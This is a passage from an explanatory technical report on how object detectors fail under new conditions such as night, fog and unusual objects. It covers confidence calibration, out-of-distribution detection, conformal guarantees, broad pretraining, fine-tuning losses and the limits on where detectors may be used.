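Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding is more useful to the truck team. The network was more likely to classify a test picture correctly the closer it was to the training pictures, whereas the share of test pictures in the hull had no obvious relationship with accuracy. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that test images fall outside the hull, but describes the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Closeness is therefore a better definition than membership of the hull, although these tests used ordinary test pictures rather than pictures from new conditions.

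### What a confidence score measures

A detector already gives each box a confidence score, so the team could simply send low-scoring boxes to a person. Classifiers, and many detectors, compute the score with the softmax formula,

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r),

where f_k is the network's raw output for class k and the sum runs over all classes. The scores always add up to 1, even for a picture of something that belongs to none of the classes. They compare the known classes with one another and do not measure how familiar the picture is.

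A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Developers can often reduce this error by dividing all raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out pictures.

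Like the miss rate, calibration is an average over a distribution. Suppose that boxes with a score of 0.9 are right 90 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent at night. If 1 per cent of these boxes come from night pictures, about 90 per cent are right overall, and the score looks calibrated. If half do, only 70 per cent are right.

Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include trucks, dogs and ships. On held-out pictures, its average confidence was 95 per cent and its accuracy 91 per cent. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, its average confidence was still 80 per cent, though every answer was wrong. The Air Force's missile program, whose confidence was reportedly far higher than its accuracy, may have had a similar problem.

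Hein and colleagues also proved that confidence can rise with distance from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The inputs to such a network divide into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw output is a linear function plus a constant. Now multiply all the pixel values of a picture by a growing factor α. From some point on, the picture stays in one region, so the gaps between the raw outputs grow in proportion to α. If the output for "truck" is 0.3α and the only other output, for "shed", is 0.1α, the confidence in "truck" is

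1 / (1 + e^(−0.2α)),

which is 0.55 for α = 1, 0.88 for α = 10 and over 0.9999 for α = 50. The theorem holds for almost every starting picture, provided that no two classes have the same linear function in any region.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to pictures. But Hein and colleagues also scaled up random noise until the CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9 per cent confident, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of the resulting pictures.

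To fix this, they trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence as far as possible. The table shows how many unfamiliar pictures pass a confidence threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary training, % accepted | Training with noise, % accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82 | 0 |
| House numbers | 78 | 12 |
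| Other kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 72 | 71 |
| Classrooms | 67 | 68 |

The remedy worked for noise and house numbers but hardly changed the results for ordinary photographs of other things. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a particular form prevents arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. This doesn't solve the truck team's problem either, because a road at night looks much more like the training pictures than noise does.

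### Objects that get no box

Unlike a classifier, a detector attaches each score to a box, so when it outputs no box for an object, there is no score to inspect. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) call this a silent failure in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows how often the standard test of warning methods overlooks unfamiliar objects that the detector draws no box around. The test runs a detector on pictures of unfamiliar objects and measures how well a warning score separates the resulting boxes from correct boxes on familiar objects. A detector trained on the driving pictures in BDD100K produced no box above the threshold for 59 per cent of the pictures in one unfamiliar set, so the published scores for that set came only from the rest. Some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures also contained people, a class the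 detector had learned, so the test counted correct boxes as errors.

Montoya and colleagues removed these pictures and sorted the rest by how similar their objects were to the training classes. Detectors were more likely to put a box around similar objects than very different ones, but also more likely to give the similar objects the name of a known class, as might happen with a fox and the class "dog". When a detector puts no box around an unfamiliar obstacle, a warning score can't help a car avoid it.

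A missing box can have several causes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) describes how non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes, can remove a well-placed box because a badly placed one scored higher. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a detector's thresholds also affect how many unfamiliar objects it ignores. It reports that VOS, a training method for recognising unfamiliar objects, produced 25 per cent more boxes on them than ordinary training. But in the test by Montoya and colleagues, VOS left 54 per cent of the pictures in the worst set without a box.

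### Feature distances, energy scores and ensembles

One remedy is to check the whole picture instead of its boxes. In the nearest-neighbour method, the team stores the features of every training picture. For each new picture, a program computes the distance from its features to the fifth-nearest stored set and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. The team sets the threshold using held-out pictures, for example so that 5 per cent of them trigger a false alarm.

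Another method, the energy score, uses the raw outputs without turning them into shares:

E = −ln Σ e^(f_k).

With two classes, raw outputs of 10 and 2 give the same softmax confidence as outputs of 2 and −6, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The energy is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second, and the method treats the higher value, −2, as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. If the largest raw output keeps growing as a picture moves away from the training data, as it can in a ReLU network, both the energy score and the confidence fail to identify the picture as unfamiliar.

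An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, often from different random starting values. The program averages their outputs and treats disagreement as a warning. Sicking, Akila and colleagues explain in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) that ensembles mainly estimate the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data, rather than from noise in the data. Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, which a small drone may not have. The networks can also make the same errors, as the copies of ResNet-50 did.

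Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether feature-based methods can tell when a detector has missed someone, which is what matters for safety. Their detector, a YOLOv8 model trained on COCO, found 64.3 per cent of the people in familiar COCO pictures. They used each method as a gate that rejects suspicious pictures, and measured how many people the detector found in the pictures that passed. Their own method uses a second network, trained on pictures labelled by whether the detector missed someone. This network turns the detector's features and those of DINO, a general image network, into two lists of 64 numbers, and a large angle between the lists marks a picture as suspicious.

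| Gate | Familiar COCO pictures, % of people found | Rain, snow and fog, % found | Sketches, % found | Average of six unfamiliar sets, % found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method by Zimmermann and colleagues | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM, which measures unusual directions in the features | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |

On familiar pictures, the nearest-neighbour gate raised the share by less than one point. This is expected, because the detector missed over a third of the people even in familiar pictures. The new method did much better there because it learned to predict misses. On the unfamiliar sets, which also include cartoons, paintings and tattoos, its average lead over the nearest-neighbour gate was only 1.4 points, and the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in accepted pictures.

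A gate raises the percentage by rejecting pictures, not by finding people the detector missed. Someone or something else has to deal with the rejected pictures. A drone operator can look at them later, but a car has to slow down or stop at once.

Checking boxes with a second model has given the lowest recent error rates. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) prompts SAM 3, a model that finds objects named in words, with the class that the detector reported. If SAM 3 finds no such object at that place, the method marks the box as unfamiliar. It wrongly marked 5.0 per cent of boxes on the familiar pictures and accepted 6.6 per cent of those on unfamiliar objects. Of the 5.0 points, 4.7 came from boxes that the detector had got wrong, where an alarm is useful. But the method checks only boxes that the detector has drawn, so it gives no warning of a truck that the detector missed.

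### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction uses a detector's scores to guarantee a limit on its error rate, without assuming anything about how the network works. To limit missed trucks, for example, a team takes 99 labelled trucks not used in training. For each truck, it records the highest score of any box that fits, or zero if no box fits. It then sorts the 99 scores and uses the fifth-lowest as the decision threshold. The detector will find the next truck with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

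The proof uses only the ranking of the scores. If the new truck comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of at most 5/100. In general, with n labelled trucks and an accepted miss rate of a, the threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores, where k is a · (n + 1) rounded down.

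This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 trucks is equally probable. If the 99 trucks appeared by day and the next appears at night, its score will probably rank near the bottom, and the guarantee no longer applies. Importance weighting can restore the guarantee only if the labelled trucks include some seen at night.

Even when the condition holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all trucks. If 1 per cent of the trucks appear at night, the detector could find 95.5 per cent of trucks by day and 45 per cent at night and still meet the target. If the detector produces no box at any score for five of the 99 trucks, the threshold is zero. The detector then has to keep every box it can produce and will still miss such trucks, so the guarantee holds only if every place in the picture counts as a detection.

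### Predicting the miss rate in new conditions

Instead of judging single pictures, the team can try to predict how often the detector will fail on a new kind of flight. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, do this for pedestrians with the formula

predicted miss rate = Σ p(c) · g(c),

where c is a combination of conditions, p(c) is its share in the new domain and g(c) is the miss rate measured for it in an earlier test. This extends the earlier calculation for day and night trucks to many conditions. It needs no labelled pictures from the new domain, only an estimate of how common each condition will be.

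Choosing the conditions is difficult because each added one multiplies the number of combinations to test. O'Brien and colleagues ranked candidates by how much information each gave about misses beyond what the conditions already chosen provided. They found that three was the best number of conditions: the brightness of the image, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and the type of scene. With ten levels of brightness and three types of scene, these gave 60 combinations. They assumed that the detector misses every pedestrian in any combination absent from the test.

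They measured g(c) on 10,000 pictures from BDD100K and predicted recall for other pictures from the same collection, divided into day and night and into small and large groups of people. Actual recall ranged from 47 to 87 per cent. The predictions were mostly within 2.5 points of actual recall for pedestrians off the road and within 5 points for those in it. Predictions for pedestrians in the road were always too low because the test set had only 484 of them, compared with 11,169 off the road, so more of the combinations were missing and counted as certain misses.

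On two other collections, recorded with other cameras, the predictions were off by about 10 points. They were too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes, so adding a constant could not fix both. The formula assumes that the miss rate for each combination of conditions is the same in the test and in use. A new camera setting breaks this assumption, even though brightness is the only one of the three listed conditions it might change.

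### What familiar pictures can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study whether any method could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. They call this task learnable if, as the training set grows, some method's error approaches the lowest possible error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that the task is not learnable if all pairs are allowed. One reason is that some pairs overlap, so the same picture can come from either distribution and no rule can label it correctly in both cases.

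Removing the overlap is not enough to make unfamiliar inputs detectable. Suppose the training set contains only clear weather. Fog may be part of the familiar distribution but so rare that no example appeared, or it may be absent from that distribution. The training set is the same in both cases, so a method gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. Fang and colleagues prove that for a standard type of network, and without overlap, learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is possible only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but far too large for this to help the truck team in practice.

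Their positive results depend on further restrictions, for example that the method only has to handle a limited number of familiar distributions that satisfy a compatibility condition. They find learning possible when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different settings need different methods rather than one universal method.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection can be learned, even if the number of training examples needed may differ from one distribution to another. Learning becomes possible if a minimum distance τ separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. A method can then accept every input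 within τ of a training example and reject the rest. The nearest-neighbour method does something similar with features.

The truck team can rely on such a gap if it only wants to reject pictures of the inside of a hangar. But daylight fades gradually into darkness, and clear air into fog, with no gap between them. The team can still set a distance threshold for these conditions, but to choose a sensible one, the team must measure where the detector starts to fail, using labelled pictures from dusk, night and fog.

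## Whether broader training data removes the limit

Instead of taking its own pictures at dusk, at night and in fog, the truck team could start from a detector built on a network that somebody else has trained on a billion or more pictures. Many of those pictures will show vehicles in bad light. There are two views of how much this helps.

### The case for each view

According to one view, broad training data makes the limit unimportant in practice, even though it doesn't remove it. A detector fails on kinds of image that its training data rarely or never contains, and a large enough collection from the web leaves few such kinds. The best classifiers trained on such collections no longer lose much accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in messy rooms. Nobody had to foresee those conditions, because people had already photographed them. A team can cover what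 the web lacks with a few hundred pictures of its own, and its detector only has to work on the images its cameras record.

The other view is that broader training data moves the limit outwards without removing it, and makes it harder to locate. Rare kinds of object keep appearing however many pictures one adds. The web contains what people chose to photograph and publish, which includes few burnt-out trucks seen from a drone at dusk. A team can look through 10,000 pictures it took itself and find that only 1 per cent show night scenes, but it can't look through a billion, especially if their owner keeps them private. OpenAI, for instance, never released the 400 million captioned pictures it used to train CLIP, a network that links images and text and that many later detectors build on. Operators are also likely to check a detector less often when it seldom fails.

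Both sides agree that a detector works where its training data has good coverage. They disagree about how much of real use falls outside that coverage, and whether a team can find out in advance.

### Altered copies of real pictures

The cheapest way to broaden a training set is augmentation. Instead of the loss on the original pictures alone, the training program reduces

L_aug(θ) = (1/n) · Σ average over t in T of ℓ(f_θ(t(xᵢ)), t(yᵢ)),

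where T is a list of alterations, such as mirroring or darkening, and t(yᵢ) is the label after the alteration. If t mirrors the picture, it also mirrors the boxes. The method assumes that developers know how each alteration changes the right answer, and that T resembles the changes the detector will meet in use.

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much augmentation helps with changes that it does not imitate directly. Their test set contains 6,782 pictures of COCO's 80 kinds of object in six unfamiliar forms: in bad weather, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and as handmade models and tattoos. They retrained a detector called YOLOX-S several times, each time leaving out one of its standard augmentations. Without MixUp, which blends two pictures into one and keeps the boxes of both, average precision on COCO-O fell from 19.8 to 17.7. Leaving out random colour changes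 lowered it by only 0.3 points.

Repainting the training pictures in other styles helped more. It raised Faster R-CNN's score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4, but lowered its score on ordinary COCO pictures by 0.7 points. The detector scores 37.4 on COCO, so most of the gap between COCO and COCO-O remained.

### Simulated and generated pictures

Developers can also render new training pictures by computer. In domain randomisation, they vary the light, textures, colours and camera position at random, often far beyond what looks realistic. They assume that if the variations are wide enough, the real world will fall within them. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on simulated pictures with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

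Suppose the truck team builds a simulator with settings for the height of the sun, the density of fog, the ground, the type of truck and the camera angle. The simulator can produce all 72,000 combinations from the team's earlier list, or as many as the team wants, with perfect labels. But if nobody thought to include dust on the lens or a tarpaulin flapping over the cargo bed, no picture will show them, and the team's coverage figure will not account for them. The simulator also needs many different truck models, as the pose experiment by Alcorn and colleagues showed.

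Image generators partly avoid this problem, because they add details that nobody asked for. But those details come from the generator's own training pictures, so it is a poor source of pictures of vehicles that rarely appear there. Generated pictures can also look different from real photographs, so a detector that does almost perfectly on them may still do badly on real ones, as the tests in *Diffuse the object, keep its label* showed.

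*Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) describes training open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects named in words, on the same objects in front of generated backgrounds. These detectors lost less accuracy than others when the background changed. Under changes to noise, contrast, saturation and lighting, they still scored higher than the others, but lost about the same share of their scores as the others did. The training had made them less sensitive to the kind of change it had simulated.

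### Detectors that take words as input

An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector turns each candidate region of the picture into a list of numbers v and each word or phrase into a list t of the same length. It then compares their directions:

s(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| · |t|).

A common way to train such a detector is to minimise

ℓ = −ln( e^(s(v, t)/τ) / Σ e^(s(v, t_k)/τ) ),

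where t is the correct description, the sum runs over all descriptions in the batch, and τ is a small constant. This raises s for matching pairs and lowers it for the others. An operator can then type "three-wheeled cargo vehicle" without training the detector again.

The method relies on the training data having linked such words to such shapes. A new word lets the detector use what it has already learned, but helps little if the training pictures for that word were few or came from another kind of camera.

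*RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a detector trained on 1.1 million pictures with about 8 million marked regions. Its image features come from an unchanged copy of DINOv3, which Meta trained on about 1.7 billion pictures.

### COCO-O from 2023 to October 2026

Mao and colleagues collected the COCO-O pictures by web search, with queries such as "cartoon + dog + car". Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO, averaged 16.4 on these pictures, less than half its score on COCO. It scored 25.1 on pictures of bad weather, 23.3 on paintings and only 9.8 on sketches.

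A better detector usually scores higher on both COCO and COCO-O, so a higher COCO-O score alone does not show that it copes better with change. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is the accuracy under a shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Mao and colleagues fitted a line to eleven older detectors, found a slope of 0.45, and defined

effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO.

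For Faster R-CNN this gives 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4, so it behaves like a typical older detector. The table also includes a version of Faster R-CNN with a better image network, also from 2023, and four open-vocabulary detectors from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' October 2026 comparison.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
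| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
| YOLOEv8-L | 45.4 | 19.8 | −0.6 |
| YOLO-Worldv2.1-L | 46.0 | 27.3 | +6.6 |
| OV-DEIM-L | 45.9 | 43.3 | +22.7 |
| RT-DETR-World-B | 47.2 | 46.2 | +24.9 |

The last five detectors score within two points of each other on COCO, but between 19.8 and 46.2 on COCO-O. RT-DETR-World-B scores almost the same on both. This is the strongest result for the first view.

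YOLOEv8-L and OV-DEIM-L both take words as input, use the same text encoder and learned to draw boxes from the same collections, yet their COCO-O scores differ by 23.5 points. The ability to take words therefore does not explain the gap, and the image network and the data used to pretrain it are more likely causes. Results from 2023 also suggest that the amount of extra data has to be very large. When Mao and colleagues started Faster R-CNN from a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has more than ten times as many pictures as standard ImageNet, its COCO-O score rose only from 16.4 to 18.7. The detector with the highest score that year was EVA, which has a billion parameters. The most robust detector trained only on standard datasets, ViTDet-H, had an effective robustness of 7.9 and ranked outside the top ten.

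Even the five modern detectors tested in *ContextShift* (2026) each lost about half their average precision between COCO and COCO-O. When the researchers changed the objects' surroundings under controlled conditions, the number of missed objects per picture rose by 24 per cent for one detector and 72 per cent for another, although the two had almost identical losses on COCO-O. On the tattoos alone, *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports a loss of 69 per cent for a version of RT-DETR and 76 per cent for Faster R-CNN.

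Two features of COCO-O make RT-DETR-World's result less reassuring for the truck team. Only one of the six groups, weather, contains conditions that a drone will encounter, and the average over all six does not show how well the detector works in fog. COCO-O's pictures also have only about four labelled objects each, compared with more than seven in COCO. A detector unaffected by the change of style might therefore score higher on COCO-O than on COCO, so nearly equal scores do not prove that the change did no harm. However, Mao and colleagues found that COCO-O's slightly larger share of single-object pictures made a negligible difference.

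### Why CLIP was robust

The same pattern had appeared earlier in classifiers. In 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP and a ResNet-101 both classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, but on sketches of the same classes CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and the ResNet 25.2 per cent. CLIP differed from the ResNet in several ways, including the number and variety of its training pictures, its use of captions and its loss function.

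Alex Fang and colleagues tested these causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet pictures and trained a network on them using CLIP's method. This network was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures, so neither the captions nor the loss function could explain CLIP's advantage. They concluded that most of the gain comes from the diversity of the training data, and little or none from the other factors.

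Part of the gain may come from how researchers measure it. Effective robustness compares each model with a line fitted to models trained on one dataset. A model trained on other data is at a disadvantage on that dataset's own test, so its score elsewhere looks surprisingly good by comparison. When Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2023) also took into account accuracy on test pictures from the other models' training distributions, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. The same problem applies to detectors such as OV-DEIM-L, which did not train on COCO. It doesn't explain their high scores on COCO-O, but it makes the exact size of their effective robustness hard to interpret.

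Diverse training data could help because it contains pictures much like the test pictures, or because it teaches a network features that also work on kinds of picture missing from the training data. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested these explanations in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed the pictures most similar to the test sets from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so it did not depend on near-copies of the test pictures.

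*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2024) separated photographs from drawings and other renditions. Networks trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions. CLIP therefore seems to recognise a new sketch of a dog because its training data included many other sketches. This supports the second view's claim that coverage still decides where a model works, and also the first view's claim that a large collection covers a great deal, since nobody had to select the sketches.

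Recognition of rare things improves slowly as training data grows. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared how often a concept occurs in the training data with how well models recognise it. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of burnt-out trucks raises accuracy by ten points, raising it by another ten takes a total of about 10,000 pictures.

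### Checking for test pictures in the training data

Test pictures are hard to keep out of training sets drawn from the web. Such a training set may include the COCO-O pictures, because Mao and colleagues found them with ordinary search engines. They warned in 2023 that large models might succeed because such pictures were in their training data.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed every picture that overlapped with their test sets from the 1.1 million they used to train RT-DETR-World. That check did not cover the 1.7 billion pictures used to train DINOv3. Meta took those pictures from public Instagram posts and has not released them. They may include some of the tattoos and cartoons in COCO-O. DINOv3 was trained without labels, so it could not have memorised the correct boxes, but it could still have learned features that suit those pictures.

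Removing exact copies from the training data also leaves pictures from the same sources, such as other frames of the same cartoon. This is a problem for anyone who takes the score as evidence that the detector will work on a kind of picture that is not on the web, though not for a team that wants to find cartoon dogs, because the training data covers that task.

### OD-LVIS and training for unknown conditions

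*ODOV* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces OD-LVIS, a dataset that combines new conditions with a large vocabulary. It is based on LVIS, which labels 1,203 kinds of object in COCO's photographs. It has 46,949 pictures in nine artistic styles and six imaging conditions: rain, haze, changed lighting, low resolution, noise and blur. The table compares average precision on ordinary LVIS pictures and on OD-LVIS.

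| Detector | LVIS | OD-LVIS |
|---|---|---|
| DVtor, the method proposed in *ODOV* | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| F-ViT, built on a version of CLIP | 36.0 | 22.2 |
| YOLOE | 35.2 | 10.3 |
| OV-DQUO | 33.7 | 19.1 |
| YOLO-World | 28.7 | 20.2 |

All five detectors lose a substantial part of their score, and their ranking changes. YOLOE scores 6.5 points higher than YOLO-World on ordinary pictures but only about half YOLO-World's score on OD-LVIS. Scores also drop when pictures are hazy or noisy. A smaller F-ViT detector scored 26.5 on the original pictures, 20.7 in the denser of two levels of haze and 13.7 with the weaker of two levels of noise. It is built on a network derived from CLIP, so training on a very broad collection of pictures had not made it tolerant of a noisy sensor. Outsiders again cannot check whether that collection included any of the test pictures, but if it did, these scores would be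 too high.

Researchers have developed special training methods for conditions that are unknown in advance, under the name domain generalisation. Some methods use training data from several sources and penalise features that reveal which source a picture came from. Others imitate new sources inside the network. They rely on the observation that the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a layer's features largely reflect the style of a picture, such as its contrast, while the pattern around the mean reflects its content. During training, the program replaces the features F with

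F′ = σ′ · (F − μ) / σ + μ′,

where μ′ and σ′ are randomly altered values. The network then has to give the right answer whatever the style. This assumes that conditions in use differ from the training pictures in the same way. A tilted camera, for example, changes the shape of a truck in the picture, and no choice of μ′ and σ′ imitates that.

The gains on OD-LVIS were small. Zhang, Han and colleagues added five existing domain-generalisation methods to an F-ViT detector that scored 14.9, and the results ranged from 15.1 to 15.8. Their own method reached 16.7. The larger version of F-ViT scored 22.2 without any such method. Testing RT-DETR-World, which is newer than these detectors, on OD-LVIS would show whether its success on COCO-O extends to haze and noise.

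### Unusual objects on the road

The most important objects for a car to detect may be ones that nobody listed. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator to insert strange objects into street photographs. To vary the objects, they combined up to four random dictionary nouns in each request, then discarded the pictures in which no object appeared. Because the objects were newly generated, no detector could have trained on these exact pictures.

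They compared open-vocabulary detectors with a Faster R-CNN trained only on COCO. The table gives the share of objects missed at a low confidence threshold of 0.1, for 179 real obstacles and 3,539 inserted ones.

| Detector and prompt | Real objects missed, % | Inserted objects missed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14 | 16 |
| Grounding DINO, "obstacle on the street" | 34 | 38 |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 44 | 54 |
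| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 26 | 49 |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 88 | 89 |
| Faster R-CNN, no prompt | 79 | 38 |

With the best prompt, broad training made a large difference. The broadly trained Grounding DINO missed 14 per cent of the real obstacles, while Faster R-CNN missed 79 per cent. But one in seven is still a high miss rate for obstacles in the road, and Grounding DINO also drew more than ten unmatched boxes per picture. Many of these may have been on cars or other objects that this test does not label.

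The wording of the prompt affected the results more than its meaning would suggest. "Object" worked well as a prompt for Grounding DINO but very badly for YOLO-World, so a team has to test the prompt along with its other settings.

Mütze and colleagues then chose a few scenes and inserted objects at 2,000 random places on the road in each. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular parts of the image, even when every inserted object was a robot, so the type of object could not be the cause. The locations of these clusters differed between scenes, prompts and detectors. Some inserted objects may have blended into the road at certain places, but real obstacles tended to go undetected in the same scenes as inserted ones, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61.

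This is good evidence for the second view's claim that the remaining failures are hard to locate. A team checking its coverage would probably list types of obstacle and weather, but would have little reason to list the lower right part of the road in one particular street.

### Medical, thermal and aerial pictures

Web collections consist mostly of ordinary photographs, so a detector trained on a billion web images can still have had little training on thermal images or X-rays. In a thermal image, brightness shows heat, so a truck with a warm engine has a bright bonnet and may have a cargo bed as dark as the road. An X-ray shows overlapping tissue instead of surfaces.

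One common test of such transfer is ODinW, a set of 35 small detection datasets. It includes aerial pictures of boats, thermal pictures of dogs and people, microscope pictures of blood cells, and pictures of chess pieces and playing cards. Without training on any of them, RT-DETR-World-B has a mean average precision of 43.8 on a commonly used selection of 13 but 20.2 on all 35, so its mean on the other 22 must be about 6. These averages don't show the results for thermal or aerial pictures alone, and some failures may come from unfamiliar names instead of unfamiliar images.

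Medical pictures have produced some of the lowest scores. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux et al., 2025) reports that Grounding DINO and Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, scored below 2 per cent on difficult medical datasets when given no examples to learn from. Newer models may do better. Broad pretraining has not always been enough even with familiar types of camera. RF-DETR, which uses pretrained features from DINOv2, missed almost a third of the imitation landmines in pictures from a new country.

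### What fine-tuning costs a broad detector

Supporters of the first view would handle specialised pictures by fine-tuning the detector on a few hundred examples. This works for the new task, but it can damage the breadth that made the detector attractive. The clearest example in *Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2. The researchers fine-tuned it on 185 pictures from a 247-picture collection with 22 classes, then tested it on 21,861 objects in COCO pictures, all from classes outside those 22.

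| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision on the new task | 63.8 | 79.8 |
| Average precision on objects outside the 22 classes | 55.6 | 7.2 |
| Share of those objects with a box at IoU 0.5, % | 98.0 | 78.0 |
| Share with a box at IoU 0.7, % | 90.1 | 37.8 |

The last two rows count an object as covered if any of the detector's top 300 boxes fits it, even if the detector names the object wrongly. OWLv2 still put a loosely fitting box around most of the objects, but it had largely lost the ability to name them. The test set for the new task could not show this because it had no labelled objects of other kinds. If the truck team fine-tunes a broad detector on trucks alone, its truck score may rise while the detector gets worse at finding cattle or people on the same road.

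The loss varies a great deal between detectors. On a similar task, RF-DETR's coverage at an IoU of 0.5 fell by only 1.3 points, compared with about 10 for Faster R-CNN and YOLOX. Bui and colleagues also found a cheap partial repair, which mixes the parameters from before and after fine-tuning:

θ_mixed = 0.25 · θ_before + 0.75 · θ_after.

They applied the same mixing to the stored averages that the network uses to scale its features. In every case they tried, across three detectors and two tasks, the repair recovered some of the lost coverage and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.5 points. A team needs a second test set with objects outside its own task to know whether the repair has worked.

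### Results that would decide between the two views

The most useful test would use pictures taken after the detector's training ended, with the camera and in the places where it will be used. Suppose the truck team photographs 1,000 independent trucks in each of several conditions, including thermal pictures and the kinds of truck that its operators find most unusual. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for the miss rate in each condition. If the miss rate is acceptable and nearly the same in all of them, the first view holds for this use. If it is 2 per cent at noon and 30 per cent for tankers under trees, a difference that an overall average could hide, the second view holds.

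To test whether varied training data can make up for a missing condition, a developer could train the same detector on two equally large collections, one without night pictures, and compare the two versions at night. If both did well, the variety in the other pictures would have been enough. If the version trained without night pictures failed, as CLIP did on drawings after training only on photographs, detectors trained on web data might still fail in any condition the web lacks.

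Whether teams can find those gaps in advance depends partly on whether developers let outsiders search the training data. If they do, researchers could check whether a detector's misses are concentrated on kinds of object and conditions that are rare in the data. If the link is strong, the truck team could search for burnt-out trucks before its first flight to judge whether the detector is likely to miss them. Blind areas like those on the road would make rarity a less reliable predictor of misses, and the team would have to find those areas by testing.

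## What standards, law and weapons policy require

The truck team can test for blind areas, but it can't test every stretch of road in every season, so somebody has to decide where the detector is allowed to operate. Industry standards, the EU's AI law and the talks on autonomous weapons all affect that decision, but they differ in how much they cover the training data.

### From approximation to limits on use

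One argument for restricting the use of learned detectors has three premises:

1. Training produces a function that approximates the desired behaviour, and nobody has a specification against which to check it for every image.
2. A test result is evidence about the conditions that the test images covered, and only weak evidence about others.
3. The people who use the detector often can't tell where those conditions end.

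According to this argument, training and testing do not give people enough control over the detector's errors, so users also have to limit where, when and against what they use it.

The first premise is hard to dispute for current detectors. The second is weaker for detectors trained on very large image collections, because some of these detectors score almost as well on unfamiliar kinds of image as on familiar ones. The third depends on the condition, since an operator knows whether it is night but may not know that a technician has changed the camera's exposure.

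The third premise also weakens the conclusion, because users can't set a limit where coverage ends if they can't see where that is. The rule "fly only by day" works because the team measured a miss rate of 40 per cent at night, and nobody can write a similar rule for a factor they haven't noticed.

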